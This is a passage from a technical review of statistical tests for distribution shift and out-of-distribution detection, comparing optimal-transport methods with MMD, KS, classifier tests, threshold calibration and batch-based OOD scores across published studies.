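W2² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

This is the squared Fréchet distance, which researchers often use to compare generated images with real ones. Estimating the covariance matrices takes about nd² operations and the matrix square roots take about d³, so the number of operations grows only linearly with the number of points, n. With d = 768 coordinates, d³ is about 450 million, which a modern computer can handle quickly.

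For a fixed number of coordinates, the estimation error of each mean and covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. But a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and small errors in all of them add up. Two samples of 100,000 points from the same standard normal distribution have a squared Fréchet distance of about 3, while a mean shift of length 1 adds only 1. A permutation test removes this offset too, but the raw value is misleading, and values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

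Relying only on means and covariances can also hide large differences. A distribution that takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, although W1 is about 0.54. If embeddings form clusters, the Fréchet distance can miss a change in the clusters' shape.

### The neural Wasserstein test

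Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, combine the projected distance with a learned witness function. Their test works as follows:

1. Split both samples in half.
2. On the first half, find k directions that make the projected W1 large, with a penalty that favours directions using only a few coordinates.
3. Train a neural network on the projected points to give high values to one sample and low values to the other.
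4. On the second half, measure the gap between the network's averages for the two samples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with different values of k and different penalties, standardize the gaps together so that they are uncorrelated, and use the largest in absolute value.

The test uses three values of k (1, 5 and 10) and three penalties, which gives nine gaps. Without a shift, the standardized gaps behave like nine independent standard normal variables in large samples, so an alarm at the 5% level requires at least one to exceed about 2.77 in absolute value. The test needs no shuffles, but its false alarm rate is only approximate. In one pair of simulations with no shift, the rate was 5.8% and 7.0%. MMD with a permutation test also reached 7.0% in one of them, so part of the excess over 5% may be chance.

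Without the penalty, the theory still requires a larger shift as the number of coordinates grows. If a few coordinates are enough to reveal the shift, limiting the directions to those coordinates removes nearly all of this dependence.

Hu and Lin compared six tests with 250 points in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which each test detected the shift, first with 60 coordinates and then with 500. The shift stayed the same size or nearly so. In the third column, the distributions of five coordinates changed shape but kept their means and variances. In the fourth, every coordinate kept its distribution, but the correlations among 60 of them changed.

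| Test | Means | Variances | Shape | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Wasserstein | 91% → 68% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Projected Wasserstein, k = 3 | 69% → 14% | 100% → 50% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 14% |
| MMD, median bandwidth | 91% → 34% | 96% → 7% | 100% → 8% | 94% → 5% |
| Energy distance | 91% → 35% | 51% → 6% | 36% → 7% | 33% → 5% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 38% → 12% | 88% → 8% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 6% |
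| Kernel witness test | 74% → 17% | 98% → 15% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 98% |

The results for ordinary MMD fit the theory well. With 500 coordinates, it still had some power against a change in means, but for the other three shifts it did little better than a test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time. The kernel witness test, which learns a witness function on half the data, kept nearly all its power against the last two shifts, so a kernel method can still work in high dimensions.

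The projected Wasserstein test did worse than MMD on the change in means, with both 60 and 500 coordinates. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, but their mean shift affected a single coordinate and their coordinates were uncorrelated. Whether projecting helps therefore depends on the details of the shift.

Hu and Lin ran the comparison and designed the test that won it. They also chose changes that could largely be detected from a few coordinates or directions, which suits a method that searches for them. They did not include MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE or an ordinary classifier test, and the simulated data were not embeddings. On real data, their test found a significant difference between two groups of brain tumours in the DNA methylation (a chemical modification of DNA) of 207 genes. This was not a hard case, because many genes' average values also differed clearly between the groups.

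## Detection rates and false alarms in published comparisons

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a test that always raises an alarm detects every shift. Hu and Lin set every test to the same 5% significance level, but they used artificial data. Most comparisons on real data omit optimal transport, and the largest one that includes it used a cruder threshold for the transport distance than for the main alternative.

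### Failing Loudly

*Failing Loudly* is still the standard benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues randomly split MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, then altered only the part of each that stood in for new data. They added noise at three strengths, rotated, moved and zoomed the images by three amounts, changed pixels to fool a classifier, removed images of one class, and combined some of these changes. They applied most changes to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

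They then reduced each image to fewer numbers. Four methods each gave 32 numbers: principal components, random projections, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it) with either trained or random weights. A classifier trained on the ten classes gave ten output probabilities or a single predicted class. They also kept the raw pixels for comparison.

For most representations they ran two tests. The first applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each number in the representation separately and raised an alarm if the smallest p-value was below 5% divided by how many numbers there were, which is 0.5% for ten probabilities. The second was MMD with the median bandwidth and a permutation test. For predicted classes they used a chi-squared test, which compares how often each class occurs. They also trained a ResNet-18 to tell old images from new and tested its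 accuracy on held-out images.

The table gives the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected, by the number of new images.

| Test | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on output probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 15% | 28% | 55% | not run |
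| MMD on the untrained autoencoder | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on output probabilities | 20% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The choice of representation affected detection rates at least as much as the choice of test. With 100 images, the KS tests detected 27% to 47% of shifts and MMD detected 28% to 43%, depending on the representation. Switching between KS and MMD on the same representation changed the rate by at most 12 percentage points.

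The classifier's detection rates were low partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues trained it. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the experiments with automated prediction software, an accuracy test detected 86% of shifts at 10,000 images instead of 67%.

These averages also depend on the mix of shifts. With 100 images, KS on output probabilities always detected the shift when only zeros remained and some were distorted. It detected the removal of zeros 7% of the time and the faintest noise 3% of the time, which is no better than the false alarm rate. A benchmark with more faint noise would have lowered every average and might have changed the ranking.

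MMD's rates also depend on the bandwidth. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) constructs a shift that leaves the data's mean and covariance unchanged. With the median bandwidth, MMD barely separated shifted data from normal data, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. With a quarter of that bandwidth or less, the AUC rose to 1.00 because the distance itself improved, not because the threshold changed.

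*Failing Loudly* did not include a transport test, so it can't show how transport would have compared with the methods in the table.

### Sliced Wasserstein with a fixed threshold

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, filled this gap with the sliced Wasserstein distance. They first reproduced three of the original tests, getting detection rates that differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then added two tests, MMD with random Fourier features and sliced Wasserstein along 100 random lines. They set the MMD threshold with a permutation test, while the sliced Wasserstein test raised an alarm whenever the distance exceeded 0.05.

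In 60 comparisons without a shift, sliced Wasserstein raised false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size. MMD's false alarm rate was consistent with the intended 5% at every sample size.

The threshold of 0.05 is a distance, not a significance level, and the distance between two samples from the same distribution depends on their size. For two samples from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the sliced distance is typically about 0.18 with 100 points in each, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. A threshold of 0.05 would raise a false alarm almost every time at the two smaller sizes and almost never at the largest. Multiplying the embeddings by ten would cause constant false alarms at all three sizes.

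The threshold is at fault. A permutation test on the same sliced distance would keep false alarms at or below 5% for exchangeable data. Pullu and colleagues call this a natural remedy but did not try it. Without such a test, the detection rates of sliced Wasserstein in this experiment can't be compared with those of MMD.

Another of their experiments used 20 artificial data streams in which the rule linking inputs to labels changed. Sliced Wasserstein and three other tests all detected the change in every stream, so the results can't be used to rank them. The same caution applies here, because a test can easily score 100% if its threshold is one that ordinary data often exceed.

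### A table of 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues also tested the methods on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. They represented each row as a vector of 11 numbers, including product and seller identifiers, similarity scores between products, and an artificial yes-or-no label. They left out the table's embedding columns, so the results concern only ordinary features.

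To create a shift, they changed the rule for the label and kept the other columns the same. At first, a row was positive if it had any image similarity, which was true of 22% of rows. Later, some rows switched towards a rule based on text similarity, which was true of 45%. In the strong version of the shift, about 26% of the labels in a fully affected part of the table were expected to change.

They divided the table into 50 consecutive buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with the same 100,000 reference rows. The change could be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Averaged over these four patterns in the strong version, the results were:

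- MMD with random features flagged 80.4% of affected buckets and 3.2% of unaffected ones.
- Sliced Wasserstein flagged 82.7% of affected buckets and about 10% of unaffected ones.

The difference in false alarms comes from very few buckets. For the sudden change, each method flagged 20 of the 21 affected buckets. MMD flagged one of the 29 unaffected buckets and sliced Wasserstein flagged three.

Pullu and colleagues also set the two thresholds differently. They set the MMD threshold near the 99th percentile of the distances in the 29 unaffected buckets of the sudden scenario. They acknowledge that they therefore measured the false alarm rate partly on the same data they used to set the threshold. For sliced Wasserstein, they kept the fixed threshold of 0.05. Setting this threshold from the same 29 buckets would have been fairer, and would probably have lowered both the false alarms and the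 detections for sliced Wasserstein.

MMD's one false alarm in the sudden scenario came from a bucket that had no artificial change but did have unusual data. Its product collections were 19% larger than normal on average, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. All the scenarios use the same underlying rows, and this bucket stood out in every one, so the 3.2% false alarm rate is probably a single odd bucket counted four times.

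Pullu and colleagues also measured the correlation between each distance and the true size of the change, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It averaged 0.94 for MMD and 0.82 for sliced Wasserstein. This favours MMD, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they ran each scenario only once. They also used only 25 random lines for sliced Wasserstein here. The change affected one of 11 columns, and averaging over random lines dilutes such a shift.

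Neither method worked in the weak version, where fewer than 0.6% of all labels changed. MMD flagged none of the affected buckets. Sliced Wasserstein flagged 10% to 17% of them, but it also flagged 8% to 10% of the unaffected ones, and its distance barely correlated with the size of the change.

### Comparisons on real embeddings

Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, applied a transport distance to real embeddings from three detectors that distinguish human speech from computer-generated speech. They asked whether recordings from newer speech generators lie further from a reference set of older fakes. The embeddings came from just before each detector's last layer and had 160, 768 and 1,920 coordinates.

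Because working in so many dimensions is hard, one study computed W1, the KS statistic and the Kullback–Leibler divergence separately for each coordinate, then summed each measure across coordinates. On recordings from 12 generators imitating one speaker, newer generators tended to lie further from the reference. The three distances gave similar rankings, with correlations above 0.8, and the study concludes that the choice of distance may not be critical.

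That conclusion covers only sums over separate coordinates, and full transport could still disagree with them. Suppose the reference points are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the current points are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each coordinate takes the values 0 and 1 in both samples, so all three sums are zero, but the ordinary W1 is 1.

The encoder made a larger difference. On a more varied collection of 54 generators, the two detectors pretrained on unlabelled speech gave similar patterns, while the distances from the third looked random. The study shows that distances can rank new sources, but it has no alarm threshold or false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would detect one. It also compares fake recordings only with other fake recordings, but an operator often doesn't know which recordings are fake.

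The preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests MMD on text embeddings from four classifiers that label chatbot prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong compared windows of 100 prompts with normal ones. MMD detected all 120 simulated shifts in the first full window after the change. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, but each classifier had only 30 normal windows, so 10% means three false alarms.

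This task was easy because most of the new prompts were harmful, the reference prompts were harmless, and safety classifiers are trained to separate the two. Leong therefore says that the experiments measure detection of a constructed change and do not show that the classifiers became less accurate.

Leong also trained a logistic regression to tell reference embeddings from new ones, and used it to estimate density ratios, which measure how much more likely each reference example is under the new distribution. Weighting each reference example by its ratio should make the reference data resemble the new data. But for three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated the two sets perfectly. It gave every reference example almost no chance of being new, so all the weights fell to the same allowed minimum and the weighting had no effect.

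When there are more coordinates than points, such as 500 points in 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can generally separate two sets perfectly even without a shift. Leong tested this for one safety classifier by randomly splitting normal embeddings into sets of 300 and 200. The regression was 94% accurate on its training points, but its AUC on held-out points was 0.53, close to guessing. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components made the weights useful again for two of the safety classifiers on one type of shift.

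A fair comparison of tests would give them all the same embeddings and the same false alarm rate. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this for transport, MMD and a classifier test on image or text embeddings. Two studies come close:

- *MSW* (2026) compares a sliced Wasserstein distance for images with the Fréchet distance, a kernel distance and another sliced distance. Each detection requires a p-value below 0.05. The paper measures the smallest change that each distance detects in at least 80% of runs with 500 images, and the number of images needed to detect a fixed change that often. It has no classifier test.
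- Lu and colleagues gave W1, MMD, KS and a classifier a permutation test each, but in a synthetic experiment where every data point was a single number. They used only 60 to 80 shuffles, and the p-values they report are about as low as that allows, so they can't rank the tests by power.

The evidence for ranking these tests on embeddings is therefore indirect. It comes from simulations, raw images and tables of features.

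### Repeated looks

Most of these comparisons test a batch once, but a deployed monitor tests repeatedly. An hourly test at the 5% level averages more than one false alarm a day.

An operator can keep the chance of any false alarm in a 30-day month at or below 5% by running each of the 720 hourly tests at a significance level of 0.05/720, or about 0.00007. A permutation test then needs at least 14,399 shuffles, because with fewer it can't produce a p-value that small. The stricter threshold also makes real shifts harder to detect.

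This correction is stricter than necessary when windows overlap. Leong's main monitor applies the KS statistic to the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier and updates it after every prompt. Neighbouring windows of 100 share 99 scores, so their results are almost the same. Leong therefore calibrated the whole process at once by running the monitor on 50 normal streams, recording the highest KS statistic in each, and setting the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

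False alarm rates still ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers. The 97th percentile of 50 values lies near the second or third highest, so chance has a large effect on it. The calibration streams and the streams used to measure false alarms also shared some prompts, so these rates are not an independent check.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 of Leong's main runs, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, a matching stream without a change also raised an alarm, or both. All the failures in this experiment were therefore false alarms.

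Another approach is to treat monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and gives each new score a p-value that measures how unusual it is compared with the reference scores. In the version Leong uses, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). An ordinary score with p = 0.5 roughly halves the wealth, while a rare one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by about 7.5. Without a shift, the average multiplier is at most 1. If this holds at every step, whatever the earlier scores were, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

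Leong's monitor runs 50 of these bets with different starting times and has no proven guarantee for long streams. On normal streams it raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, although those streams reused the reference scores. The low false alarm rate came with less power to detect shifts. In one simulation where the share of shifted prompts gradually rose to 20%, it detected the change in 13% of streams for the Llama Guard classifier, compared with 97% for the KS monitor.

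Repeated checks can help if the monitor accumulates small differences. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal average, minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. In Leong's simulations, CUSUM could detect a shift in a steady 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts, while the KS monitor needed 20% of prompts to be shifted to be reliable. However, CUSUM's false alarm rate on more varied traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

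### Dependent data

Even a single test can raise too many false alarms if its points depend on one another, like consecutive frames from one drone flight. Suppose both samples consist of sessions that each contribute ten identical embeddings, so a sample of 1,000 points contains only 100 independent ones. The standard deviation of the difference between the two sample averages is then √10, or about 3.2, times what it would be with independent points. A one-sided test of that difference with a nominal 5% level will raise a false alarm about 30% of the time.

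If the sessions are independent, an operator can shuffle whole sessions, as Hung does with survey respondents, or keep one point from each session, which leaves a smaller sample. Leong recommends sampling at session boundaries when traffic is strongly correlated, but warns that this alone doesn't make the data exchangeable.

Results from different windows also depend on one another if they share a reference sample. Pullu and colleagues compared every bucket with the same reference rows. If those rows are unusual, the distance rises for every bucket, so false alarms come in clusters. An operator might see no false alarms for months with one reference sample and many in the first week with another.

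### An unrepresentative reference

False alarms also increase when the reference sample leaves out some kinds of normal data. Leong tested this with a mixture of harmless prompts that included ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. With a threshold set on more uniform prompts, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The experiment used one classifier's scores, so the size of the effect may differ for embeddings.

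As with the slanted sixes in MNIST, the test detected a real difference that needed no attention, and using a permutation test does not prevent such alarms.

Three of the tests on Trendyol's table, including an exact MMD test with 200 shuffles, flagged 98% to 100% of the unaffected buckets. These tests used the first 10,000 reference rows and the first 20,000 rows of each bucket instead of random samples. In the KS test, product and seller identifiers differed much more between the reference and bucket rows than the artificial label did, even when the label had changed. Pullu and colleagues suspect that varying bandwidths caused MMD's failure, but the way they chose the rows could also explain it.

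Random sampling from both periods would remove differences caused only by row order. An operator can also drop identifiers, because a larger seller number has no meaning as a quantity. Neither step helps if the reference period was an unusual one, such as a holiday week.

Regularly replacing the reference with recent data lets the monitor adapt to harmless changes, and Leong recommends this for long deployments. But a slow, harmful drift can then become part of the reference before any single comparison detects it. Also comparing new data with an old, fixed reference makes the total change visible.

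### Setting a threshold from normal traffic

The same calibration procedure works for transport, MMD and classifier scores:

1. Collect normal data that cover the usual variation, including different times of day and types of input.
2. Set aside the reference sample that the live monitor will use.
3. Divide the remaining data into long stretches, such as weeks, and keep each stretch in its original order.
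4. Run the whole monitor on each stretch, with the same windows as in deployment, and record the highest value of the statistic.
5. Set the threshold from these maxima and check it on normal stretches that played no part in choosing it.

Setting the threshold from the maximum score in each normal stretch of data accounts for overlapping windows and for dependence within a stretch. If the threshold is the highest maximum from n stretches, and the next normal stretch is exchangeable with them, that stretch has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of raising a false alarm. Nineteen normal weeks are therefore enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% per week.

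The same guarantee for a whole year would require data from 19 normal years, which few operators have. They can instead accept occasional false alarms and make them easy to investigate, for example by having someone inspect a few inputs from the flagged window. They also need to recalibrate after changing the encoder, the window size or the way they sample inputs, because each of these affects the distances between normal samples.

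## Whether transport can flag a single input

An alarm about a batch doesn't show which inputs are unusual, and some systems need to reject an unusual input before the model acts on it. Optimal transport compares distributions, so it isn't obvious how to apply it to one input.

### Only one possible plan

If the current sample is a single input, every reference point has to send all its mass to that input. Only one transport plan is valid, so W1 is just the input's mean distance to the reference points.

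Suppose half the reference points are at 0 and half are at 10. An input at 0 is ordinary. It is 0 away from half the reference points and 10 away from the rest, so its W1 distance to the reference set is 5. An input at 5, where there are no reference points, is 5 away from all of them, so its W1 distance is also 5. W2 is worse because it ranks the unusual input as more normal, with a squared distance of 25 for the input at 5 and 50 for the input at 0.

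The same thing can happen with embeddings. An encoder trained on labelled classes tends to put each class in its own cluster, and an unfamiliar input can land between clusters.

The distance to the nearest reference point separates the two inputs in the example, since it is 0 for the first and 5 for the second. Partial transport can also separate them. If the input receives only a share s of the reference mass, the optimal plan takes that mass from the closest points, so the average distance moved is the average distance to those neighbours. This is a nearest-neighbour score, which can be computed without transport theory.

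Transport can add something only if each side has more than one point. Some methods therefore represent a single input as its own distribution, and others transport it with a batch.

### WOOD and class probabilities

A classifier's output for one input is already a distribution, because it gives each of K classes a probability. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, use it as follows:

1. Compute the input's class probabilities, p₁ to p_K.
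2. For each class k, find the cost of moving all the probability to k.
3. Use the lowest of these costs as the score, and flag the input if the score is above a threshold.

The idea is that a familiar input should already have nearly all its probability on one class. But since everything has to move to a single class, there is again only one valid plan. If every move between two different classes costs 1, moving everything to class k costs 1 − p_k, and the score is

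1 − (the highest class probability).

WOOD's first version scores an input as 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability, which gives exactly the same ranking as the classifier's confidence, already a standard baseline. In the second version, the cost of a move depends on the probabilities themselves, and the paper's proof reduces the score to 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of class k. Neither formula needs a transport solver. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first score is 0.1 and the second is 0.185. For three equal probabilities, both are about 0.67.

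WOOD is distinctive because it trains the classifier on both labelled normal images and examples of OOD images, and rewards it for giving the OOD examples a high score. This teaches the classifier to spread its probability over many classes when an image looks like one of those examples.

The table gives WOOD's miss rates, the share of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold flags 5% of normal images. ODIN adjusts the classifier's probabilities and slightly alters the input. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an embedding lies from the training data, relative to the data's usual variation in each direction. The WOOD column uses the version that sets the transport cost of every move to 1.

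| Normal images | OOD images | ODIN | Mahalanobis | WOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 78% | 17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 16% | 19% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 4% | 17% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 13% | 49% | 0% |

These results don't show how well WOOD would reject kinds of input that were absent from its training, which is usually what an operator needs it to do. Wang and colleagues describe no separate collection of outliers for training, so the OOD training examples apparently came from the training portions of the same datasets that supplied the OOD test images. A classifier trained to treat house numbers as OOD should easily reject more house numbers.

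At test time, WOOD requires only the input itself, with no batch and no reference sample.

### Attention in machine translation

A translation model provides another distribution for a single input. For each word it writes, the model assigns weights, called attention, that sum to 1 over the pieces of the source sentence. Averaging these weights over the whole translation shows how much the model drew on each part of the source.

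Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, use this distribution to find hallucinations, which are translations detached from the source text. In one example, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

The method combines two scores. The first is the transport distance from the translation's attention to an even spread, with all source pieces treated as distance 1 apart (the total variation distance). For four source pieces with attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.45. This score catches translations for which most of the source sentence received little attention.

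The second score uses the positions of the weights as well:

1. Collect the attention distributions of 250,000 good translations from the same model.
2. Pick up to 1,000 of them whose length is within 10% of the new translation's.
3. Compute W1 between the new distribution and each of these.
4. Average the four smallest distances.

This is a nearest-neighbour method that compares whole distributions instead of individual points, using W1 as the distance. Both distributions in each comparison contain many points, so the single-point problem doesn't arise.

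The combined detector uses the first score if it is above the 99.9th percentile for good translations, and the second score otherwise. Guerreiro and colleagues tested it on 3,415 German–English translations. Human annotators had marked 294 of these as hallucinations. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
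| Distance from even attention | 0.80 | 72% |
| W1 to the nearest good translations | 0.84 | 48% |
| Both combined | 0.87 | 48% |
| The translation model's own confidence | 0.83 | 59% |
| CometKiwi, a model trained to rate translations | 0.87 | 54% |
| LaBSE, a model that compares sentences across languages | 0.92 | 27% |

The best detector that uses only the translation model was based on transport, but LaBSE, which simply measures the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the translation, was much better. At the threshold in the table, the combined detector would catch 265 hallucinations but also flag about 1,480 other translations, about a third of which would contain some kind of mistake.

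The average covers very different results. The combined detector's false alarm rate was under 4% for translations unrelated to the source, but 65% for those only partly detached from it. The detector also misses translations that merely copy the German sentence, because attention then moves through the source in the usual order.

Taking positions into account improves the second score only a little. When Guerreiro and colleagues replaced W1 with a distance that counts every move as 1, however far it goes, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.82. Limiting the comparison to translations of similar length helped more, since the AUC was 0.81 without it.

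The method detects unusual behaviour in the model, so it is not strictly OOD detection, since a model can hallucinate on an ordinary sentence or translate a strange one well. Detecting unusual behaviour may be more useful, but it requires access to the model's attention weights and a store of past ones.

### Entropy of an input's column

The other approach keeps each input as a point but transports a whole batch at once. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, do this with the embeddings of the training set and of the test inputs:

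1. Scale all the embeddings to length 1 and compute the cosine distance between every training point and every test input.
2. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to find a smoothed plan from the n training points to the m test inputs.
3. Take the column of the plan that belongs to test input j, and multiply it by m so that it adds up to 1. Each entry qᵢ is now the share of the input's mass that comes from training point i.
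4. Compute the entropy of the column, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, and flag the input if it is high.

A normal input should receive most of its mass from a few close training points, which gives low entropy. An OOD input has no close training points, so it should receive a small amount of mass from each of many points.

The method handles the example at the start of the section. The reference points are at 0 and 10, the inputs are at 0, 5 and 10, and the smoothing parameter ε is 5. The input at 0 gets 88% of its mass from the reference point at 0, and its entropy is 0.37. The input at 5 gets half from each reference point, and its entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two reference points.

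Feng and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate for encoders with ordinary training. The energy score is a single number computed from all the classifier's outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN (scenes) | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 67% | 60% | 79% | 81% |
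| Mahalanobis | 87% | 84% | 62% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61% | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| Column entropy | 2% | 22% | 45% | 57% |

These are large improvements, and the method is about as fast as nearest neighbour, taking 64 seconds rather than 67 to process 20,000 images. It performs worse when the OOD images resemble the normal ones. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, it missed 77% of the OOD images, compared with 86% for nearest neighbour.

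The transport method also uses information in this comparison that the other methods don't have. Nearest neighbour and the others score each image separately, while the column entropy depends on the whole unlabelled test set, including the OOD images. When Feng and colleagues divided the test set into smaller batches, the entropy method beat a Mahalanobis-type score only when the batches had more than 32 inputs.

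The entropy score can't work with only one input. All n training points must then send all their mass to that input, so its column in the transport plan is uniform and the entropy is log n regardless of the input.

### OT-DETECTOR and class names

An operator may not have the training images. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, replace them with the names of the normal classes. They use CLIP, a pair of networks that embed images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a jay lies close to the phrase "a photo of a jay". The method needs no training on the task:

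1. Take 256 random crops of each test image. Keep the 20 that CLIP assigns most clearly to the same class as the whole image, and average their embeddings.
2. Embed the class names, and compute the cosine distance from every image to every name.
3. Find a smoothed plan that moves the batch of images onto the class names. Every image has the same mass, and every name must receive the same mass.
4. Give each image two scores, which are the largest amount it sends to any one name and 1 minus its share of the total transport cost.
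5. Take a weighted average of the two, and flag the image if the result is low.

The main test used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as normal data and four other collections as OOD data. The method's average miss rate was 23.7%, compared with 35.9% for the energy score and 42.7% for MCM, a simple score based on CLIP's similarity between one image and the class names. The strongest competing method, NegLabel, missed 25.4%. It compares each image with the class names and with thousands of unrelated words, and flags the image if it is more similar to the unrelated words.

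Transport contributes to the result. Adding the two transport scores to the MCM baseline cut its miss rate from 42.7% to 29.5%, while adding only the crops cut it to 38.7%.

However, the figure of 23.7% requires the entire test set as one batch. With smaller batches, the average miss rate rises quickly:

| Images per batch | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 60.4% |
| 128 | 42.8% |
| 1,024 | 32.7% |
| 5,096 | 26.3% |
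| Whole test set | 23.7% |

MCM and NegLabel score each image separately, so their rates don't depend on the batch. OT-DETECTOR needs a batch of about 128 images to match MCM, and at 5,096 images it is still slightly behind NegLabel. This is probably because it requires every class name to receive equal mass. With 16 images and 1,000 names, each image has to spread its mass over at least 63 names, even if it clearly shows a jay.

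Liu and colleagues also chose the weight between the two scores separately for each OOD collection, which an operator can't do without knowing what inputs will arrive. Averaged across the collections, their published results give 24.8% at the best single weight, so the separate tuning accounts for more than half of the lead over NegLabel. On the other hand, NegLabel puts the phrase "the nice" before each class name because it worked best, and with that phrase OT-DETECTOR's rate fell to 21.5%.

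Its clearest advantage is on OOD images that resemble normal ones. With 100 ImageNet classes as normal and 10 similar ones as OOD, it missed 23% of the OOD images, compared with 40% for NegLabel and 64% for the energy score. That could justify using it in a service that checks large batches overnight, but NegLabel is the better of the two for a service that must answer immediately. None of the methods it was compared with is newer than 2024.

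### How the rest of the batch changes a score

Both batch methods can give the same input different scores depending on what else is in the batch. Neither paper tests the effect of changing the share of OOD inputs. That share was always large in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Half the test images were OOD in the comparison with CIFAR-10, and about 72% were OOD in the one with SVHN.

Suppose the reference points are at 0 and 10, and ε = 5. If the normal inputs are split evenly between 0 and 10 and the OOD inputs are at 5, the entropy is 0.37 for each normal input and 0.69 for each OOD input. These values stay the same for any share of OOD inputs from 1% to 99% of the batch.

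That depends on the symmetry of the example. If the OOD inputs are at 3 instead, and there are very few of them, each has an entropy of 0.62, while a normal input at 0 has an entropy of 0.37. When OOD inputs make up nearly the whole batch, these entropies rise to 0.69 and 0.54. The OOD inputs still have the higher entropy, but a threshold of 0.5, which separated the two when OOD inputs were rare, now flags the normal input too.

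A batch with few OOD inputs can be worse if its normal inputs are unbalanced. Suppose nine inputs are at 0 and one is at 5. The reference points at 10 hold half the mass, and all of it must be transported, so much of it goes to the inputs at 0 and their entropy rises to 0.69. The input at 5 is closer to 10, so it receives 86% of its mass from there. Its entropy falls to 0.40, and the method ranks the only OOD input as the most normal in the batch.

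OT-DETECTOR's first score fails in the same way if we treat 0 and 10 as two class names. The OOD input sends 86% of its mass to one name, while the normal inputs send at most 54%. The second score still ranks them correctly, but narrowly, with average moving distances of 5.0 and 4.6.

This is ordinary label shift. A clinic that sees only healthy patients one morning would produce such a batch, and so would a drone filming 64 consecutive frames. The published tests avoid the problem because the normal images in the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets are evenly divided among the classes.

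The entropy score also can't detect an equal increase in all of an input's distances to the reference points, whatever the batch. Sinkhorn's algorithm produces the same column as before. An input at 20 is 10 further from both reference points than an input at 10, so the two always get the same entropy. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 limits this problem.

A simple remedy for the changing batch is to test each new input together with a fixed set of normal ones. With 999 held-out normal inputs, the new one makes up 0.1% of the batch. The usual p-value for a single input is then valid if all 1,000 inputs are exchangeable when the new one is normal. This requires solving a new transport problem for every input. A version that needs less computation solves the problem once on normal data and keeps the factor aᵢ that Sinkhorn's algorithm finds for each reference point. For each new input, it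 gives reference point i a share proportional to aᵢ exp(−Cᵢ/ε), where Cᵢ is the distance between the two. But this version is close to a smoothed nearest-neighbour method, and neither paper tests whether it keeps the advantage of using a large batch.

### Transport during training

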